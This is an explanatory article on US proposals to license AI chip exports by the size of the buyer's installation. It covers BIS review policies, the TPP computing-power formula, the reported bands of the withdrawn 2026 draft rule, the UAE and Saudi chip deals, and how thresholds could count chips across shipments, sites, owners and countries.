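# Licensing AI chip exports by installation size: thresholds, exemptions, monitoring and limits on clustering

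## How AI chip exports are licensed and how computing power is counted

Export licensing by installation size is a proposed way of controlling trade in AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Governments would set the terms of each sale by the number of chips the buyer wants in one place. A small order would go through with little formality, while a very large one might need an agreement between governments. The United States came closest to such a system in early 2026, when the Commerce Department sent a draft rule to other agencies for comment. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* and CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, the thresholds were about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. The department withdrew the draft within weeks and never published it. The scheme relied on the existing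 American system of export licenses and an existing formula for calculating a chip's computing power.

### Licenses, exceptions and review policies

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular recipient abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces US export rules, handles licenses for AI chips. It gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them and prohibit unlicensed shipments, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

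Many goods under BIS's authority need no license. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it will end up, and who will use it for what purpose. A classification code identifies the item. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090, and computers containing them fall under related codes, so a seller can't avoid the controls by mounting the chips in a server before shipping them. The exporter then checks the code against a chart of countries. Even if the chart shows no license requirement, the identity of the user or the purpose of the purchase can create one.

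These controls still apply to a chip or other American item after its first sale, no matter how many times its owners resell it. A reexport, under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when a dealer in Germany sends American servers on to Vietnam. A transfer (in-country), under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. A data center in Hanoi makes such a transfer if it sells its servers to a firm across the city, or if it keeps them but changes what it uses them for. Both reexports and transfers can require a license, just as the original export did.

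BIS applies the same rules to chips made in foreign factories, such as those that the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. Its foreign direct product rules extend US jurisdiction to certain items that foreign plants make with American technology, software or equipment, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

A license exception is a standing permission to export without an individual license, provided the exporter meets listed conditions. One exception for advanced chips, which BIS describes on its page *License exceptions*, still requires the exporter to notify BIS before exporting and wait for an authorization number. The notice may name only one end user and one ultimate consignee (the party abroad that finally receives the goods), and no distributor may take part.

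If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a license. BIS handles the application under a published review policy, which sets its starting position before it considers the facts. Under a presumption of approval, BIS expects to grant the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless the applicant can overcome the presumption, which comes close to a ban for most would-be buyers. Under case-by-case review, BIS starts with no presumption either way.

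Until January 2026, applications to ship high-performance AI chips to China met a presumption of denial. BIS then moved certain chips to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, stresses that strict conditions apply. Exporters still need a license for these chips, but they now have a better chance of getting one.

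Case-by-case review commits BIS to little, however. *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (Legal 500, 2026), a commentary by lawyers on the rule of November 2026, takes the phrase to mean that BIS is open to issuing licenses, but lists the factors BIS will weigh among the questions it has left unanswered. Those factors could include the size of an order. The withdrawn draft rule would have made size an explicit factor. *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, Bloomberg, 2026) reported that approvals would have depended partly on how much computing power each end user wanted.

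A license can also carry conditions. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, licenses for advanced chips going to the Middle East usually forbid companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo from using the chips, either on site or over a network. An approval may therefore bind the buyer for years after delivery.

### Who needed a license before November 2026

BIS established the model for licensing AI chip exports in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. From 17 November, exporters of advanced AI chips needed a license in two situations.

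One licensing rule depended on the country. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists 45 countries, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Vietnam. BIS has since changed some of its country groups, and Legal 500 puts the number just before November 2026 at approximately 40. Applications for China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Applications for the other listed countries, such as Saudi Arabia, faced a presumption of approval unless the buyer belonged to a company from an embargoed country.

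The other situation depended on the buyer's ownership. A company needed a license anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Brazil therefore needed a license, even though Brazil was not on the list.

Some exporters later doubted whether the ownership requirement still applied. In January 2025, the Biden administration had made it part of a new worldwide license requirement under its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the 2025 diffusion rule), and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. A year later, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the ownership requirement remained in force because it dated from 2023.

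Neither test depended on quantity. A Malaysian company with no restricted parent and an ordinary commercial purpose could buy ten chips or a hundred thousand without a license. When an exporter did have to apply for a license, BIS asked about quantity. The regulations as of August 2026, which CustomsMobile reproduces, told applicants to state the total computing power of each item on the form, and BIS considered that figure when deciding on the application.

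### Total processing performance

The figure on the form uses BIS's own measure, total processing performance or TPP. BIS defines it for a single chip as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), and AI models repeat it in enormous numbers. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets that gain. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800.

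If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The speed taken from the datasheet must be the one for "dense" calculation. Many chips can run faster by skipping some of the zeros in suitably prepared data, a technique called sparsity, and their makers often advertise that higher speed.

Take the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip released in 2022, as an example. Nvidia lists its speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits, both with sparsity. The dense speeds are half of those, as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page for users of a university computing service, also notes. The following calculation is for the SXM, the more powerful version of the chip.

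| Type of number | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 32-bit (standard) | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| 64-bit (tensor core) | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The highest result is 15,832, so an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Using the advertised speed without halving it would give nearly 31,700. The H100 version that plugs into a PCIe expansion slot is slower, with a TPP of about 12,100. When officials or analysts convert a threshold into "H100-equivalents", they normally divide it by about 15,800.

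BIS uses TPP first to decide which chips to control. A data-center chip falls into the most tightly controlled group, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into the group if its performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough. BIS added this density test in 2023 because, according to Mondaq, a buyer could otherwise have matched the restricted chips by buying a larger number of smaller ones.

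TPP doesn't account for how much memory a chip has, how fast data moves in and out of it or how well it exchanges data with other chips, all of which affect how much useful work it does. But anyone with a datasheet can calculate it, and the aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs. Eight H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 127,000, and a thousand have about 15.8 million. The rule now in force uses a threshold of 12 million, or about 750 H100s by the TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

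### From chip to cluster

Data centers run AI chips in groups. A server is one computer that contains several AI chips alongside ordinary processors, memory and network connections; Nvidia (2024) lists H100 servers of the SXM type with four or eight AI chips. A rack is a cabinet that holds a number of servers. Some newer racks hold 72 AI chips, connected by wiring so fast that they can work almost as one machine. A cluster is a larger group of chips, often spread over many racks, on a network that lets them share a single computation. An installation is the chips that one user operates at one site, whether or not a network joins them.

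During training, software feeds data through an AI model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. For a large model, this takes far more arithmetic than any single chip can handle, so engineers divide the work among a cluster of thousands of chips, which exchange partial results as they go.

A buyer's total computing power matters because it determines whether a large training run is practical. The 2025 diffusion rule would have controlled the weights of certain models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. One H100, working on 16-bit numbers at its theoretical peak, would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. A thousand would need a little over three years, and a hundred thousand about twelve days. Real training runs take considerably longer because chips never sustain their peak speed, but the time still falls roughly in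 proportion to the number of chips if the network connecting them is fast enough. A rule based only on the type of chip would therefore treat a university department with two servers the same as a company preparing to train one of the world's largest models.

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS wrote that the most advanced models require large clusters, and that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their biggest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. It therefore proposed to judge applications partly by the quantity of computing power, alongside the destination and the buyer's security measures. But BIS also held that the world could not get the full economic benefit of advanced AI unless trustworthy foreign buyers could obtain chips in large quantities. The size of a purchase therefore shows what the buyer could do with the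 chips, and how much is at stake if the government has misjudged who the buyer is or where the chips will go, but it is not enough to show that the buyer is dangerous.

### The rules from January 2025 to November 2026

BIS published the diffusion rule on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, it announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was abandoning the rule, which it never enforced. The draft with the size thresholds went to other agencies in late February 2026, and a notice of the review appeared on a government website on 26 February. The press reported its contents on 5 March, and the Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March. A different rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the diffusion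 rule and replaced its worldwide license requirement with narrower controls, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes. The new rule has a numerical threshold, but it applies to the computing power that a data center supplies to restricted companies. The United States has no general system in force for licensing AI chip exports by installation size.

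## What the 2026 draft required at each size

What outsiders know of the unpublished draft comes from journalists. It ran to 129 pages, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*. Bloomberg broke the story on 5 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a rule under which companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Alper and Nellis of Reuters published their own account the same day, based on a document Reuters had seen.

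Reuters briefly described the draft's size bands. Tom's Hardware and Fudan University's analysis *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) give a different version, apparently drawn mainly from Bloomberg.

| Size of installation | Reuters | Bloomberg, as later summaries give it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possible license; exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents clustering | Faster approval or an exemption, for up to 1,000 GB300s |
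| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government | Preclearance before a license application, disclosure of business activities, on-site inspections |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US officials as well | The same (no separate line at 100,000) |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers or security guarantees | Security assurances from the host government and investment in US AI, for one organization's GB300s in one country |

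### Small and medium-sized installations

Buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips would have faced the lightest requirements, but these were still stricter than the rules then in force, which let an ordinary company in Germany or Japan buy AI chips without a license. Alper and Nellis report that under the draft even a small installation could need a license unless the exporter and the buyer accepted the two technical conditions. Tom's Hardware instead describes an accelerated approval. Both may be right, since the draft could have offered a quick license to every small buyer and an exemption to those who accepted the conditions, but neither outlet explains how the two were related.

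Above that size, Tom's Hardware reports, a buyer would first have needed preclearance from the Commerce Department. In ordinary licensing, the exporter files an application and BIS reviews it. Under the draft, the department would have reviewed the project first, and the exporter could have applied for a license only if the department was satisfied. Operators would also have had to disclose their business activities and how they used the infrastructure.

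The press accounts give no criteria for passing this first review, and they don't specify whether the buyer or the exporter would have requested it or how long it would have taken. Fudan's analysts inferred that BIS would demand the purpose of the data center, its business model, the names of customers renting its computing power and the architecture of the AI models involved. If they were right, a cloud company's customers might have objected to the disclosure, but BIS might have withheld the chips without it.

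Fudan's analysts also thought that preclearance would borrow from BIS's validated end-user program. Under that program, BIS vets a foreign company in advance, and exporters can then ship approved items to it without individual licenses. A precleared buyer, however, would still have needed a license.

Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need "government-to-government assurances", meaning promises from the buyer's government to the American one, according to the document that Alper and Nellis describe in Reuters. The document cited Saudi Arabia as a country that had already given such assurances to buy advanced chips. Read literally, "up to 100,000" would include the smallest buyers, but the separate exemption for them suggests a range of about 1,000 to 100,000.

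In Bloomberg's account, a national research center in Europe that wanted 5,000 chips would have gone through preclearance and then applied for a license. In Reuters's account, its government would also have had to make promises to Washington, even for this fairly modest purchase. A single agreement covering every buyer in a country would have reduced the burden considerably, but neither account mentions one.

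Alper and Nellis add that US export control officials might visit installations of up to 200,000 chips. Tom's Hardware describes consent to on-site inspections as a condition of the license for medium-sized installations generally. BIS already carries out end-use checks abroad to verify who has an exported item, where it is and what it is for. Fudan's analysts expected such checks to become routine under the draft, with officials inspecting the servers and reading the data center's operating logs.

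The draft may have paired visits with government assurances because a license can require a buyer to admit inspectors but can't require the buyer's government to let American officials work on its territory. Reuters does not give the drafters' reasons.

### The largest installations

Accounts differ on what the draft would have required at 200,000 chips. Alper and Nellis report that officials were considering whether to require either investment in US AI data centers or security guarantees. According to Fudan, a project would have needed both, and Tom's Hardware also lists both.

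The accounts also differ on who would invest. Reuters refers to foreign nations, while Tom's Hardware refers to the operators of the installations. The difference matters little for a state-owned buyer, but for a private company in France it determines whether the money comes from taxpayers or shareholders.

Fudan calls the condition "matching investment", but none of the accounts gives a ratio. The buyer might have had to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spent on chips, or on the whole data center, including land, buildings and power. Or it might have had to finance an American data center of equal capacity. Tom's Hardware assumed a dollar-for-dollar match with local spending, which would require the buyer to raise twice the capital and put half of it in the United States. Tom's Hardware concluded that the buyer's costs would in effect double, but that overstates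 the burden, because the buyer would own a stake in an American data center and could earn money from it.

### What the figures count

Reuters gives its thresholds in "chips" without naming a model. Tom's Hardware and Fudan both specify the GB300, and Fudan adds "or chips with equivalent computing capacity" for the lowest band. The numbers in the two versions match if the Reuters figures also refer to GB300s. If they refer to any controlled chip, a buyer of older hardware would have reached each threshold with much less computing power.

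News reports can easily confuse chip equivalents with physical chips. In November 2025, Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported that Microsoft's latest licenses covered more than 60,000 Nvidia chips. Microsoft had announced the *equivalent* of 60,400 A100s, an Nvidia chip first sold in 2020. It planned to ship the far more powerful GB300s, so the number of physical chips was much lower than the story suggested.

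It is also unclear whether the bands applied to each order or to everything a buyer had accumulated. A company that ordered 60,000 chips one year and 60,000 the next would stay below the 100,000 line if BIS looked at each order alone, but a running total would put it at 120,000, in the band with possible visits. Reuters refers both to "installations" and to the number of chips that firms want. Eastland, reporting for Bloomberg, refers to the computing power each end user was seeking, while Fudan writes of a "shipment ceiling" for the smallest band. Only the top band as described by Tom's Hardware, for GB300s deployed by one organization within one country, clearly implies a running total, since deployed chips include those bought earlier.

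Even that wording leaves some cases unclear. Fudan's analysts mention Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with capacity from 200,000 GB300s and was building sites in Europe. If the threshold applied to each country separately, such a company could have stayed below it by spreading its chips across several countries. BIS would also have had to decide whether to attribute the chips to Nscale, which would operate them, or to Microsoft, which would use them.

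### The Gulf deals

The Commerce Department cited the 2025 deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia as its model for the new rule. In a statement on X on 5 March, which Alper and Nellis quote, it said that it had advanced exports "through our historic Middle East agreements" and was discussing how to formalize that approach. Both countries needed licenses under the 2023 rules, and both wanted very large numbers of chips.

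The UAE agreement came first, on 15 May 2025, when the US and UAE governments unveiled plans during a visit by President Trump for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, beginning with 1 gigawatt. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The department's companion text, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, promised a joint working group within 30 days to implement and monitor the agreement.

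The two governments did not give a number of chips in their announcements. According to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg report, the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. Later approvals covered smaller batches, which companies and officials described in different units.

| Approval | Recipient | Quantity |
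|---|---|---|
| Under the Biden administration | Microsoft, for use in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for use in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s |
| Reported October 2025 | Oracle and other US companies in the UAE | Several billion dollars' worth |
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| November 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |

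#### Security terms

The UAE agreement relied heavily on American control of the data centers. According to the Commerce Department's May release, the agreement reserved the computing power for large US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and committed the two governments to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks on anyone who used it. In the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American companies will operate the data centers" and that the agreement contained strong guarantees against diversion.

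By November the Commerce Department was also approving sales to local companies. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not list, and promised continuous monitoring by BIS. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that the underlying government agreements contained terms against diversion, but that the people familiar with the agreements would not describe the conditions on the two companies.

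Some of the companies' own promises are public. G42 had earlier promised to divest from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Bloomberg in October 2025 that his company had given US officials detailed guarantees, including that it would buy no Huawei equipment (Bloomberg Government, *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025).

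UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes two further safeguards. The Microsoft investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The name is a little misleading, because Microsoft and G42 announced the agreement themselves after consulting both governments. G42 is also piloting a system that lets US partners see in real time what its American chips are doing. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called that system voluntary, so it is weaker evidence of what a license would have required.

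#### Investment in return for chips

KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* quotes a White House statement that, as its side of the bargain, the UAE would invest in, build or finance US data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". According to Bloomberg's October report, the UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received. Matching the capacity of the data centers and matching the value of the chips can require very different investments, because chips are only part of the cost of a data center.

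A much larger UAE pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years stood behind both. The Associated Press put the UAE's annual economic output at roughly $540 billion, so the pledge equals about a quarter of output every year for a decade. According to the Bloomberg report, the UAE had not broken the pledge down into specific projects, which makes it hard to tell how much of the investment the chip deal caused.

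The Saudi terms are vaguer. During the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025, Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion and signed a memorandum on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) lists both but gives no formula linking them, although Tom's Hardware reports that Saudi Arabia, too, had to match its AI spending dollar for dollar.

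#### Delay and disagreement

Licenses came slowly. Microsoft dates its approvals to September 2025, four months after the deal was announced in Abu Dhabi. Approvals for Oracle and other American companies became public in October, and G42 did not get approval until 19 November. According to the embassy, the UAE's ambassador confirmed delivery of a first batch of advanced chips only in May 2026, a year after the deal.

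Part of the delay came from the investment condition. A US official told Bloomberg that the October licenses followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a reciprocal amount, and Bloomberg expected later permits to depend partly on further plans. Officials could tie licenses to investment plans for two governments that were eager to buy and had enormous funds. Under a worldwide rule, they might have had to do the same for dozens of governments, many with far less money.

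The deal also divided the administration. Some officials told Bloomberg that the May agreement's security conditions were not detailed enough for a country with close ties to Beijing. They also thought the United States had received too little for raising the planned quantity from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, replied that the policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that Biden's restrictions had pushed Gulf countries toward China. The evidence of a Chinese threat in the Gulf was modest. Huawei had offered UAE customers a few thousand older-generation chips and remote access to better systems in China. Some officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei could not supply much more.

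The Gulf deals were an imperfect model for size bands because they had no scale of installation sizes. They set a planned annual total for a country and then approved named companies. G42's 35,000 GB300s would have been far below the draft's top band, but the agreement covering them included matching investment. In that respect, the draft would have required less of most buyers than the deals it was supposed to formalize.

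The UAE arrangement has since moved further from counting chips. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule effective 10 July 2026, lets the UAE government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a license. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) lists the approved companies, which include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American firms including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or seek approval again. The rule bases access on the recipient's identity, and BIS's explanation of it mentions no limit on quantity.

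### Arguments over the draft

Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden who now works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft could help the government deal with the diversion of chips to China and make the construction of the most powerful AI supercomputers more secure. In early 2026 BIS had no routine way to learn in advance who was buying how many chips outside the listed countries. The draft's worldwide license requirement would have given it that information, even for sales it readily approved, so it could have noticed, say, a little-known trading firm ordering thousands of chips.

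But Khan also called the requirements "overly broad, applying globally", and feared that the administration meant to use them to bargain with allies. That fear was reasonable. Alper and Nellis noted that the proposal would give the administration ample leverage to negotiate investment in the United States, and Axios reported that Trump regards chip exports as a bargaining tool. The investment condition is also hard to defend as a safeguard against smuggling, because building a data center in the United States does nothing to secure chips in another country.

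Keeping a large share of the world's AI computing power in the United States is a reason to build there, but it gives little reason to make an ally's purchase depend on such investment. The Biden administration had pursued the same aim through the 2025 diffusion rule.

Fudan's analysts objected on grounds of sovereignty. European and Southeast Asian governments that wanted their own AI infrastructure would have had it within their borders, but American officials would have decided whether it could be built, inspected it and learned who used it. The objection is strongest against site visits and disclosure by cloud companies, and weaker for the smallest installations, for which neither version of the draft mentions visits.

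A White House official, by contrast, told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said on export controls or the administration's policy of encouraging exports of American AI technology. Trump's remarks on exports had been inconsistent. In an interview broadcast the day before Microsoft announced its UAE licenses, he said of Nvidia's most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States."

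An industry source quoted by Axios called the draft "diffusion 2.0". The Commerce Department rejected the comparison, calling the diffusion rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and promising not to return to it. Both schemes required licenses for exports to most of the world, but the diffusion rule, according to CNA, sorted countries into three tiers: allies could receive unlimited chips, much of the world could receive a limited number, and countries of concern could receive none. No such tiers or fixed national limits appear in the accounts of the 2026 draft, and Alper and Nellis found nothing in it about the weights of AI models, which the diffusion rule would have controlled. The draft might therefore have been more flexible for many countries, but it would have been stricter for close allies, which the diffusion rule had exempted from most restrictions.

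### The withdrawal

The draft had gone further through the government than officials later suggested. One administration official told Axios that it was a "very, very early set of ideas", but the same article reported that it was the sixth version from BIS and had left the Commerce Department, a step that requires Lutnick's signature. It then went to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that coordinates the review of other agencies' new rules.

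*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the federal rulemaking blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS submitted the draft as a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". This also suggests that the draft was at an advanced stage. The law exempts BIS's export rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments first. If the draft had cleared review, the size bands could have taken effect without the public seeing a draft.

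According to Axios, the agencies' comments were due on a Thursday, apparently 12 March. The next day, the budget office's website showed that the review had ended and that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the rule, with no reason listed. According to CNA, a US official said the rule had only ever been a draft and the discussions reported in the press had been preliminary. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine global leadership in AI with national security. That fits the White House comments to Axios, but nobody in the government confirmed it.

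Three days later, on 16 March, the Commerce Department opened a new phase of its American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of US companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data storage, AI models and security. The program promotes sales and sets no licensing thresholds. A different part of the department runs it, and Fudan's analysts treat it as a parallel policy rather than a replacement for the draft.

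In mid-2026, a letter to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee, complained that the promised replacement for the diffusion rule had still not appeared after more than a year. BIS issued the replacement in November, and it is now in force. It has no size bands, but it extended licensing to five more countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

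## What a size threshold counts, and how the thresholds compare

A limit of 1,000 chips can be strict or lenient depending on which chips the government adds together, and press accounts of the 2026 draft do not make clear which it would. For example, suppose a cloud company based in Poland wants 3,000 GB300s. It plans to install 900 in Warsaw, 900 in Kraków and 1,200 in Bucharest, and its supplier will deliver them over two years in ten shipments of 300. The table applies the 1,000-chip limit under each possible way of counting.

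| Unit of count | The company's figure | Over 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| One shipment | 300 | No |
| The buyer's total for a year | 1,500 | Yes |
| One site | 900, 900 and 1,200 | Only in Bucharest |
| The owner's holdings in one country | 1,800 in Poland, 1,200 in Romania | Yes, in both |
| The owner's holdings worldwide | 3,000 | Yes |
| All chips in the country | The company's chips plus everyone else's | Depends on other buyers |

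### Shipments, sites, owners and countries

A limit per shipment is the easiest to check, because the quantity is on the invoice, but this company would never reach it. The 2025 diffusion rule used a per-shipment figure only to trigger a notice. Exporters relying on its exception for small quantities had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s).

A yearly total catches a buyer that splits a large order among several shipments or suppliers, if someone adds them up. But the total resets every January, so a buyer that took 900 chips a year would stay under the limit and own 2,700 after three years. It could also buy through a separate subsidiary for each site, unless the government treated the whole corporate group as one buyer.

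Counting by site best matches the concern about training, since chips in one building are easy to join into a cluster. The Polish company would need approval only for Bucharest, and it could avoid even that by moving 300 of those chips to a fourth site. A site limit can also combine the chips of unrelated firms. If three such firms each put 900 chips in the same rented building, the site would hold 2,700, although no firm could use more than 900.

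The November 2026 rule, which counts the computing power that data centers supply to restricted companies, adds linked data centers together. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these include digitally linked sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Under that test, the Polish company's three sites would count as one if the company ran them as a single cloud, even though they are in two countries.

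BIS has also tried asking exporters about the finished cluster. Under the 2025 diffusion rule, exporters who used a notification procedure to send less powerful chips to China had to state whether the chips would join a cluster and, if so, the completed cluster's aggregate TPP. This covers more than the individual shipment, but the answers depend on the buyer's plans, which may change after delivery.

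Counting all the chips an owner holds in a country removes the advantage of splitting them among sites. An owner could still spread its chips over several countries, and a customer could still rent from several owners. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials were considering a similar count for China in early 2026, which would limit each Chinese company's purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. AMD's comparable MI325 chips would have counted toward the same limit, so a company could not have exceeded it by buying from AMD.

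A country total limits how much computing power could come under one government's control, largely regardless of the size of any particular buyer. Under such a limit, the Polish company might fail to get 300 chips because a competitor had used up the allocation, or get all 1,800 for its Polish sites because it applied first.

The government must also decide when a chip stops counting. BIS described its 2025 country allocation as an "installed base", from which chips would drop out if they failed or the owner moved them elsewhere. But it planned to track the allocation through the purchase orders attached to license applications, which record what a buyer may import rather than what is running. If a supplier replaced 100 failed chips in Warsaw, the new order would add 100 to the count, and BIS would need another way to learn that the old chips had failed. The Semiconductor Industry Association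 (2025), the trade body for US chip companies, complained in its comments on the rule that the allocations did not allow for such replacements.

The association also warned of double counting during manufacturing. In its hypothetical example, silicon with a real capacity of 0.9 million TPP crossed several borders while being made into finished chips, and a total of 2.7 million TPP was counted against countries' allocations. BIS had partly addressed this by not counting shipments under a separate manufacturing exception. But Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that BIS narrowed that exception in a second rule a day after publishing the first. The most powerful chips then qualified only if they came from an approved or authorized designer, so the problem remained for other designers' products.

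### Chips or computing power

A threshold that counts chips must define a chip, because a name like GB300 can refer to more than one object. Nvidia builds each Blackwell Ultra GPU from two pieces of silicon that work as one, then combines two of these GPUs with an ordinary processor in what it calls a superchip. An order for 3,000 GB300s could therefore mean 3,000 GPUs or 3,000 superchips containing 6,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the bands of the 2026 draft in GPUs. If the drafters meant superchips, each band would allow twice as much computing power. Aggregate TPP avoids the problem because the total is the same whichever object counts as a chip.

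Nvidia's specifications give the GPU a dense speed of 15 petaFLOPS, or 15,000 trillion operations per second, on 4-bit numbers. This is consistent with the 1,080 petaFLOPS Nvidia lists for a full rack of 72 GPUs. Multiplying 15,000 by the bit length gives a TPP of 60,000. On 8-bit numbers the dense speed is 5 petaFLOPS, which gives 40,000, and 16-bit numbers also give 40,000. The GB300's official TPP is the highest of these results, 60,000, which is about 3.8 times that of an H100.

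That ratio exaggerates the improvement for some work. The previous generation, the GB200, had a 4-bit speed of 10 petaFLOPS, giving it a TPP of 40,000. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* notes that the GB300 has the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds as the GB200. The GB300's TPP is 50% higher, yet a developer who trains models on 8-bit numbers gets no extra arithmetic speed from it. Nvidia promotes its 4-bit format mainly for running finished models (inference). On 8-bit numbers, a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

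The table shows how successive chip generations change the effect of a 1,000-chip limit and of a fixed limit of 26.9 million TPP, the 2025 rule's figure for small quantities. The row for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, is a rough guide because the chip's speed comes from Sun's *NVIDIA System*, an unofficial compilation from October 2025.

| Chip | TPP | 1,000 chips, in H100-equivalents | Chips within 26.9 million TPP |
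|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 670 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 3,800 | 450 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 8,800 | 190 |

A limit on the number of chips loosens as chips improve. A buyer limited to 1,000 chips could get almost nine times as much computing power by waiting for Rubin instead of buying H100s, without any government decision to allow the increase. A fixed TPP limit keeps the permitted computing power constant, but it becomes stricter relative to ordinary customers' orders. In 2022 a buyer could have bought more than 200 eight-chip H100 servers before reaching 26.9 million TPP, whereas about six racks of GB300s would reach that limit.

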